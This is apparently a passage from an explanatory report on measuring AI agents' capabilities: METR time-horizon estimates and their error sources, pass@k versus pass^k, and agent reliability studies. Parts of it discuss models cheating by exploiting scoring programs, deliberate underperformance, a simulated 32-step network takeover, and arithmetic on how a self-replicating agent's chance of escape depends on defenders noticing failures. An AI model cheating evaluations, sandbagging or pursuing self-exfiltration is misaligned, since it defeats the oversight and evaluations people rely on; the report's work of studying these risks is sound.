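| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |

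Six of the seven new estimates lie inside the old intervals, and the seventh, for the later version of GPT-4, falls just below. This is a weak test of the old intervals because the two suites share most of their tasks, so the estimates should have moved much less than they would with entirely new ones. The changes also follow a pattern, with estimates falling for the oldest models and rising for the newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection rules. The bootstrap does not account for such a change.

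METR recalculated the time horizons without the 34 of 228 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, in case models had seen them in training. The 34 include all five tasks from RE-Bench. Most 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and the model seems especially good at such work. METR concludes that the successes are probably real and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.

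If a policy set its threshold at a ten-hour horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 would be above it on the full suite and below it on the private tasks. Both choices of tasks are reasonable, as METR says. Both results are also well inside the published interval, which is too wide to establish whether the model is above or below the threshold.

### Beyond the end of the suite

The next leading model exceeded the range the suite could measure. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, estimating its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and including its warning about values above 16 hours. News of a record spread quickly, though the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* included METR's caution about noise.

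"At least 16 hours" gives only a lower bound on an agent's time horizon. To locate the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, curves with horizons of 20 and 60 hours fit the results almost equally well. The test can still show that the agent's horizon is above a low threshold, but not that it is below a high one.

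### Comparing agents and measuring the trend

Pairing agents on the same tasks makes comparisons of horizons more precise, as it does for scores, because a suite that happens to be too easy lengthens every agent's horizon. The published intervals do not show this benefit because METR calculates each agent's interval separately. In the January figures, the intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap across most of their range, but that does not mean each is equally likely to be the better agent. To compare them, an evaluator would resample the tasks repeatedly, using the same sample for both agents each time, and record the ratio of their horizons. The benefit is limited because agents differ in which tasks they do well on, as the RE-Bench results show. METR describes the errors in comparisons as only "a bit smaller" and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above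 the previous best.

The trend over several years is known much more precisely than any single horizon. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The horizon grew 91-fold, or six and a half doublings, from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Even if the true horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 were half that, there would still have been five and a half doublings, and the doubling time would be only about 18% longer. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time.

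ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar result by varying how the analysis treats human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves varied more. The check did not cover the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times would understate the length of those tasks relative to the easy ones, and the doubling time could change.

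Doubling times depend more on the starting date and on the choice of tasks. The January figures from METR give all three periods, again before the correction:

| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day doubling time for the larger suite still uses old estimates for the models before 2023, because METR could not retest them all. For the period since 2023, the larger suite shortens the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, mainly because it lowered the horizon estimates for early models and raised those for recent ones. A shorter period contains fewer doublings, so an error in one recent horizon has a larger effect on the estimated doubling time. The January data suggest that progress sped up, but the present rate is still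 uncertain.

### The update of November 2026

The assessment by Kinniment and colleagues, which METR published on 20 November 2026, adds more open-ended tasks as well as longer ones, according to Newsroom America. With the longer tasks, METR can again observe strong agents failing, which it needs to place an upper limit on their time horizons.

Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays both figures from The Information, so they are less certain than figures taken directly from METR. If the new horizons have the factor-of-two error that METR has found in the past, an estimate of 40 hours could mean anything from 20 to 80 hours.

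A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. It is therefore not clear evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down, especially as the tasks have changed. METR's original headline figure was about seven months, measured from 2019. News reports compare the 3.6 months with a four-month doubling time in METR's original chart, but four months is closer to the rate since 2023.

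At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by 3.6 months of progress. The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months. An evaluator who relied on the estimate alone could expect leading models to cross a threshold many months before or after they do.

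## Errors that the confidence interval leaves out

METR's confidence interval measures *sampling error*, which comes from testing an agent on a limited set of tasks and runs. Adding tasks of the same kind reduces this error. Mistakes in the curve, the recorded task lengths or the scoring shift the whole interval, and adding such tasks does not correct them.

Suppose an agent's true horizon is 6 hours, and a mistake of this kind doubles the estimate to 12. If the interval extends by a factor of two each way, it runs from 6 to 24 hours and just includes the true value. Using four times as many tasks would make the estimate look more reliable by narrowing the interval to between 8.5 and 17 hours, but the estimate would still be 12 hours, and the interval would now exclude the true value.

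### Failures on very easy tasks

METR's S-shaped curve predicts that a capable agent almost never fails a very short task. Real agents occasionally do, and these failures strongly affect the fit. Suppose an agent passes nine of ten runs at a one-minute task. A curve that predicts 99.9% success has a log-likelihood of −6.9 on those runs, and one that predicts 90% has a log-likelihood of −3.3. A smaller slope avoids most of the penalty, but the same slope applies to the whole curve. The curve therefore also falls more slowly among long tasks, and a strong agent's curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

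In a March 2026 test, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every run at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell substantially only for this model, whose horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

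The regularization penalty had also flattened the curves. The intervals that METR published before correcting this error did not reflect it, because METR applied the penalty in every resample.

METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. Some allowed for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, and others dropped the S-shaped curve and followed the observed success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. For recent models, these alternatives gave 50% horizons up to 35% lower than the published figures and 80% horizons up to 100% higher.

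METR compared curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published estimate. The difference is small compared with the confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, but it is a reason to think the published estimate is too high.

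### When longer tasks are no harder

METR's standard curve also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption in their October 2026 analysis of 26 AI systems. One of their models uses a *spline*, a flexible smooth curve, to convert human time into difficulty in the same way for every system. The other adds *item-response theory*, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability. This second model gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

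In both models, difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises roughly as METR assumes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted their two models to four fifths of the task families at a time and predicted results for the rest. Both models predicted better than METR's shared-slope curve on all 12 accuracy measures, though some differences were small. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

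Leading agents now have horizons of many hours, so this flat stretch matters little to them, but a suite with longer tasks could contain another. If 40-hour tasks were no harder for agents than 20-hour tasks, a slight improvement could double an agent's horizon and carry it past a threshold.

A horizon curve also cannot show why success falls as tasks get longer. An agent might have the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, or the risk might rise as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that both can produce exactly the same curve if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Repeated runs can help distinguish them. Under Zhao's assumptions, if the risk were constant, an agent would be exactly as likely to pass a one-hour task in both of two runs as to pass a two-hour task once. In METR's older data, five leading models passed both runs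 more often than a constant risk would imply.

This result could arise because the risk of failure rises during a task, or because the time humans take is only a rough guide to difficulty. Zhao concludes that researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations. If the risk does rise, a developer might get more work done with an agent by breaking long jobs into short ones, and a time horizon measured on whole tasks would understate what the system can do.

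### Noise in the task lengths

METR estimated the noise in its task lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and experts' estimates with times that people later recorded. About 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of roughly three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging four attempts would reduce the factor of three to less than two, but 26 of the 31 longest tasks have only expert estimates.

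These errors do not cancel out. The longest recorded task times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. If a task recorded as 20 hours really takes ten, an agent that passes it gets credit for 20-hour work. This makes the 50% horizons of the strongest agents too long. Recording a long task as a short one adds failures among the apparently short tasks, which makes 80% horizons too short.

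As a simple check, METR recorded every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, but some stayed above eight hours. METR takes this as a sign that gross overestimates of task length do not explain the long horizons. However, the cap does not correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six.

METR also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it:

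1. METR multiplies the task lengths by random factors, whose size it bases on the noise already in the data, and fits the curve again. It does this 200 times at each of several noise levels.
2. It measures how the average horizon changes as the noise increases.
3. It extends that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise at all.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the trend implies that adding as much noise as the data already contain multiplies the 50% horizon by about 1.57. Dividing 11 hours 59 minutes by 1.57 gives 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. The table gives the results for four curves. The approximate figures in the second column are calculated from METR's percentage changes.

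| Curve | 50% horizon before correction | After correction | After correction, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, at least 0.5% failures | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, same slope for all agents | about 8 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

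The four curves agree much more closely after the correction. METR concludes that noise in task lengths could account for 25–40% of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon under the standard curve, but warns readers not to rely heavily on this figure because the last step of the correction extends a trend to a noise level that METR cannot observe. When METR added about as much noise as was already present, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase. The right correction could therefore range from zero to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to 50% horizons.

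*Think Fast*, which tests models that answer without writing out their reasoning, also found that most 50% horizons were slightly shorter when it used only tasks with measured human times, though the smaller task set made the results very noisy.

Every corrected figure in the table is inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, but that interval is for the uncorrected estimate. If the correction shortened the estimate from every redraw by the same 36%, the interval would run from about 3 to 42 hours.

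### Slow human testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human times are too long as well as noisy. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the original suite had about three successful attempts per task. Testers earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and only the fastest person on each task won the bonus for speed. Witkin argues that this gave most testers a financial reason to work slowly, although he doesn't measure how much they slowed down.

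His stronger evidence comes from METR's own checks. On problems from METR's code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers. In recordings of 50 attempts, people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Leaving failed human attempts out of the task times has the opposite effect. METR excludes them because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than six hours. Including these attempts would lengthen the recorded times, and therefore the horizons.

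METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours. Under that definition, the testers' unfamiliarity with the code is not an error, but it becomes one when a reader takes a 12-hour horizon to mean 12 hours of work by a company's own engineers. If those engineers are 5 to 18 times faster, they would need between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes for the same work. This problem affects policy thresholds about replacing a company's researchers, but not those set in METR's own units.

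Witkin concludes that the METR graph "cannot be saved", which goes further than his evidence. Inflated human times mean that a 12-hour horizon represents less than 12 hours of human work, but an agent that passes more of the same tasks is still better at them.

### Cheating and faulty scoring

In June 2026 METR gave three estimates for the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differ in how METR counted cheating. The highest is at least 23 times the lowest, a wider range than the published interval for Claude Opus 4.6. If a policy set its threshold at 40 hours, the model would be below it on the lowest estimate and above it on the other two.

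An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. A run in which the agent exploits the scoring program does not show whether the agent could have done the task honestly. Counting such runs as failures tends to make the estimated horizon too short, and counting them as successes tends to make it too long. The estimates that leave them out or count them as successes are also well beyond the longest task in the suite, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

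If a model cheats on a task and reviewers miss it, the attempt counts as a success. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating, which suggests that scores could be much too high without such a review.

Public solutions could inflate scores too. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite and found public solutions for 11 of them. But most models' 50% horizons stayed about the same when METR left out the public tasks, so memorised answers probably explain little of their performance.

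Broken tasks can make an agent look less capable than it is, since it may do the work and still fail. METR points out that if 2% of tasks were faulty, no agent could pass more than 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every agent would be zero. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to broken tasks, but three among the 31 longest would lower the best possible score on those 31 by almost ten percentage points.

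### Agents that could do more

*Elicitation* means finding the scaffold, instructions and budget that get the best performance from a model. Poor elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. In the 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 64% of the software issues with one scaffold and 35% with the other. An evaluator who had only the second scaffold would have put the model far below a 50% threshold, and more runs would only have narrowed the confidence interval around that wrong answer.

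A small token budget can similarly lower the score. An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task even if it was close to finishing, and running out seems most likely on the long tasks that matter for thresholds. If token limits cause an agent to fail three tasks it would otherwise have passed in a 30-task test, its score falls by ten percentage points, about as much as the standard error from the choice of tasks.

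The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR does not test models in Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools. It attributes much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 to such tools. The size of this effect is hard to judge from programmers' experience, because a major update to Claude Code came out alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. METR has studied the question, and its February report lists research on how different scaffolds (the software around a model, such as these tools) affect time horizons.

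A model might also deliberately underperform. For GPT-5, METR judged this unlikely after the automated review of the model's reasoning. Such a review works only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is actually doing. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

Elicitation errors almost always lower the score. An evaluator can miss the best scaffold, but no scaffold lets a model pass tasks beyond its ability without cheating. The main exception occurs when an evaluator tries many scaffolds on the test tasks and reports the highest score, which is partly luck. METR avoids this by choosing scaffolds on separate practice tasks.

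### From test tasks to real work

An agent can pass test tasks honestly and still do badly at real work. METR, as quoted by Witkin, lists several ways the test tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, the agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and the environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it. An agent trying to copy itself across hostile servers would have none of these advantages. In METR's original 2025 data, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks that took people at least a minute.

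Training may widen the difference between test performance and real-world performance. Developers train models on tasks that a program can grade, and METR's tests also use such tasks. METR says that a gradable test can avoid overestimating real-world performance only if it is more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which is difficult. Ability also varies greatly between types of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

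In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from company data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do for AI researchers. At Google, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, while extrapolations from benchmarks put this 80% horizon at roughly six hours, 41 times longer. For OpenAI, the extrapolated horizon is roughly nine hours, but Naam's figure is 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

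The long horizons in this comparison are estimates from Epoch AI's general capability index, not METR measurements of the same agents. The estimates rely on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. If this method overestimated the newest models by ten points, that error would account for a factor of four in their estimated horizons.

The horizon also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. A logistic curve through these two rates, with each placed at the middle of its range, gives a horizon of a little over two hours at a 50% success rate but about 16 minutes at 80%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to only 25% on those that involved writing the code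 that runs finished models.

METR warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time. Its November update includes more direct tests of judgement. Besides the unsuccessful attempt to design evaluations, models had to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than humans.

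### Which way the errors push

| Source of error | Effect on the measured result | Evidence of its size | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | 50% horizon too long, 80% horizon too short | Other curves lower the first by up to 35% and raise the second by up to 100% | False positive at 50%, false negative at 80% |
| Noise in task lengths | 50% horizon too long for the strongest agents, 80% horizon too short | Perhaps 25–40% of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | False positive at 50%, false negative at 80% |
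| Testers who do not know the code | Horizon too long in insiders' time | Factor of 5 to 18 on METR's own code | False positive |
| Missed cheating | Too high | Unknown | False positive |
| Honest ability hidden by cheating, or broken tasks | Too low | Unknown | False negative |
| Weak scaffold, small budget or holding back | Too low | 29 points between two scaffolds for one model | False negative |
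| Tidy, checkable tasks | Too high for real work | Up to 33 to 41 times at 80% success, by Naam's estimate | False positive |

An evaluator cannot multiply these figures together, because they overlap. Naam's gap, for instance, already includes the difference between newcomers and insiders.

For a threshold based on the 50% horizon, most of the errors with a known size make a strong agent look more capable than it is. Correcting them could move an agent from above the threshold to below it, but would only lower the estimate for an agent already below. A finding that an agent is below the threshold is therefore more likely to be wrong because of poor elicitation, broken tasks or the treatment of cheating than because of these errors. Better scaffolds, larger budgets and closer reading of failed runs would do more to prevent such a false negative than further work on the curve, which would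 help little.

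## Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

A success rate averages over all of an agent's runs, but some threats depend on whether the agent ever succeeds, and others on whether it ever fails. Researchers measure these separately, and the same agent can be above a threshold on one measure and below it on another.

### Two measures and how to estimate them

The usual score, *pass@1*, is the probability that a single run at a task succeeds. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed.

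Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one try per problem and 70.2% with 100 tries.

Pass^k came three years later, in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. In customer service, an agent that gets a refund right only on the third try is not much use. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o handled about 61% of the shop's requests correctly in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

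To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs the agent *n* times on a task and counts the successes, *c*. The evaluator then considers every possible group of *k* runs out of the *n*. There are C(*n*, *k*) such groups, of which C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures and C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes. The estimates for the task are therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

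and the evaluator averages them over all tasks. Suppose an agent passes four of six runs. Six runs make 15 pairs, of which one contains two failures and six contain two successes. Pass@2 is therefore 14/15, or 93%, and pass^2 is 6/15, or 40%.

Treating the observed success rate of two thirds as the true rate gives 89% for pass@2 and 44% for pass^2. Chen and colleagues show that this method underestimates pass@k on average. The same method overestimates pass^k on average.

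The formulas work only when *k* is no larger than *n*. With METR's usual six runs per task, an evaluator cannot estimate how often an agent would succeed at least once in 100 tries without further assumptions.

### Three agents with the same average

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Always passes half the tasks, never passes the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
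| Always passes a third, never passes a third, passes the rest half the time | 50% | 66% | 34% |

The first agent has a (1/2)^5, or about 3%, chance of failing all five runs at a task, and the same chance of passing all five. Repeating a task doesn't change the second agent's result. The third resembles GPT-5 on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours.

A second run of each task is enough to start telling these agents apart, because the first agent's two results differ on about half the tasks and the second agent's are always the same.

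GPT-4o's pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had had the same 61% chance of passing every shop request, and 61% if it had always passed a fixed 61% of the requests and failed the rest. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases.

The choice of measure can also determine whether an agent crosses a threshold. In the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent had a pass@1 of 34% and a pass@5 of 53%, while another had a pass@1 of 64% and a pass^5 of 49%. Each agent would be above a 50% threshold on one measure and below it on the other.

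### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A later saved version of the model, or checkpoint, finished in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

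With only ten attempts, chance can change the success count considerably. The exact 95% confidence interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, is 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. Each interval contains the success rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For the earlier version's three successes in ten, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

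The intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, but comparing the two versions directly is more informative. If nine successes fell at random among 20 attempts, ten by each version, they would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60% would take about 40 attempts by each version.

There is other evidence that the newer version is better. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts. No model had previously solved this simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the later version as much stronger, though part of its evidence comes from AISI's tests.

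Suppose an attacker makes five independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^5, and all five succeed with probability *p*^5. Applying these formulas to the ends of each interval gives the ranges in brackets.

| | Earlier version (3 of 10) | Newer version (6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% (7–65%) | 60% (26–88%) |
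| At least one success in five | 83% (29–99.5%) | 99% (78–over 99.9%) |
| Five successes in five | 0.2% (0–12%) | 8% (0.1–52%) |

For the earlier version, the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be under a third or close to 100%. This uncertainty matters less when an attacker can make more attempts. An attacker would need three attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success if the true rate is 65%, and 44 if it is 7%. An attacker who can retry freely would get in either way, so the uncertainty is mostly about how many attempts it would take.

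### When one success is enough

An AI system that tries to copy itself onto outside computers may need only one success, so pass@k is the natural measure. But this holds only if failures have little consequence for the system, and in particular if nobody notices them.

Suppose a defender notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the agent out for good. An attempt can end the contest in two ways, by succeeding (probability *p*) or by failing and being noticed (probability (1 − *p*)*d*). After any other result, the agent simply tries again. Its chance of eventually succeeding is therefore

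*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With a 30% chance of success per attempt, the agent is certain to succeed eventually if nobody notices its failures. Its chance falls to 81% if the defender notices one failure in ten, and to 46% if the defender notices half. If the defender notices every failure, the agent gets only one try, so pass@1 is the right measure.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful when they share a target. Suppose a third of networks have a weakness that the agent exploits nine times in ten, and the rest have none that it can find. The average success rate is again 30%, but five attempts at one randomly chosen network succeed at least once only 33% of the time, not the 83% expected if they were independent. Five attempts at five different randomly chosen networks do succeed at least once 83% of the time. An agent looking for any computer to run on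 can try different networks, whereas an attacker who wants one particular company's data has to keep trying the same one. AISI's ten attempts were all at the same simulated network, so they cannot show how much success varies between networks.

Dependence between attempts can also help the agent. An agent that keeps notes on why earlier attempts failed may do better on later ones, and a pass@k calculated from fresh runs would then be too low.

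Replication also needs more than a first success, because a population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt and time for 20 attempts makes two new copies on average, so its population grows, while an agent with a 60% chance and time for only one attempt makes 0.6, so its population dies out. Growth therefore depends on the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts, which neither pass@k nor pass^k gives. METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not sustain one against a determined search, so survival looks harder than the initial launch.

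### Many tries with a cheap check

AI research involves a lot of trial and error, and a developer can run an agent many times and keep the best result. Pass@k describes this well if someone can tell which result is best. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests choose among the *k* answers.

Chen and colleagues' data show how much the success rate depends on the oracle, in this case the tests. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one try, and 77.5% with 100 tries when the tests were used to choose among the answers. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model, it solved 44.5%, which is about five sixths less of a gain over one try.

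When a check is imperfect, most of the answers it accepts can be wrong. Suppose an agent finds a correct answer in one try out of 100, and a check accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. In 10,000 tries, the check would accept about 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers would be correct. Running the agent more times produces more accepted answers but does not raise that percentage.

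Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts at their flight-delay task typically raised the final score by 0.0081 (95% confidence interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), nearly as much as switching to a larger model. But they first had to reject the attempts that broke the data rules, since these had the highest scores. Even the gains from attempts that followed the rules were partly specific to the test data. On flights from a later year, the agents' programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original.

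Pass@k is a good measure for research work such as speeding up code, where a program can measure the result in minutes. It is poorly suited to choosing a research direction, because a hundred proposals are of little use if judging each one takes months.

Evaluators who do want to measure pass@k should also tune the agent for it. Chen and colleagues found that one model did best at a temperature of 0.2 when given one try and 0.8 when given 100, because higher temperatures produce more varied answers, which are more likely to include a correct one. An agent tuned for single runs may therefore look less capable of finding a rare success than it is.

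### Long chains without a check

A single mistake can ruin a long job if nobody checks the work along the way. Suppose all 32 steps of AISI's attack are equally hard and independent, and a failed step can't be repaired. An agent that finishes 30% of its attempts must then get each step right 96.3% of the time. Raising that by about two percentage points, to 98.4%, doubles the completion rate to 60%.

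Scores that give credit for partial progress hide how rarely a model completes a whole task. On Shi and colleagues' office tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available points but completed 3.8% of the tasks.

Pass^k is only a partial guide to success on long chains of tasks, because it measures repeated runs at the same task, while a long job usually consists of different ones. On five different tasks drawn at random, an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task gets all five right with probability (1/2)^5, or about 3%. An agent that always passes half the tasks and never passes the others has a pass^5 of 50%, but its chance of getting all five right is also about 3%, because each new task is equally likely to come from either half.

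Consistency matters when an operator or the agent can identify the tasks the agent always passes and limit its work to those. It also matters when a job repeats the same step many times. For a long job made of varied steps, the success rate on each step matters more.

Agents can also repair their mistakes. With a 10% error rate per step and no repairs, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 0.003%. If the agent notices and fixes nine errors in ten, the chance rises to 37%. An agent's ability to recognise its own errors may therefore matter as much as its error rate.

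### How reliable current agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency and self-knowledge directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks and ran each task five times. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. For the second, τ-bench, they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

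The models became much more accurate over those two years, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong.

Whether a model passed or failed a given task often changed from run to run, even with the temperature set to 0 wherever the model allowed it. The measure of this, *outcome consistency*, is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed. It equals 1 if all runs at each task give the same result, and 0 if exactly half the runs at each task succeed. With five runs per task, which cannot split evenly, an agent with a true 50% chance of success at every task would score about 0.2 on average, so very inconsistent agents look a little more consistent than they are.

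Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. It may also be partly because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded. The average rating was closer to the true success rate in recent models than in older ones. Recent models were also better at telling their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, but on GAIA this ability did not noticeably improve, and in some of the newest models it got worse. An agent that can't tell its successes from its failures may still estimate correctly that it fails about a fifth of the time, but it doesn't know which tasks it failed, so it can't fix those failures or ask for help with them.

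Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered many models' scores, but most models coped well with tool errors and changed data formats. Scores on these two measures were already near their maximum, which left less room for the overall reliability score to rise.

The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that running agents at a temperature of 0 may make them look more reliable than they are in normal use.

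They argue that the need for reliability grows with autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but may be unacceptable if it works alone. That argument applies to tasks people want the agent to complete. If the task is dangerous, the agent's inconsistency does little to reduce the risk when it can try again unnoticed.

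### Why 99% reliability is so hard to measure

METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, mainly because failures are rare at that level of reliability.

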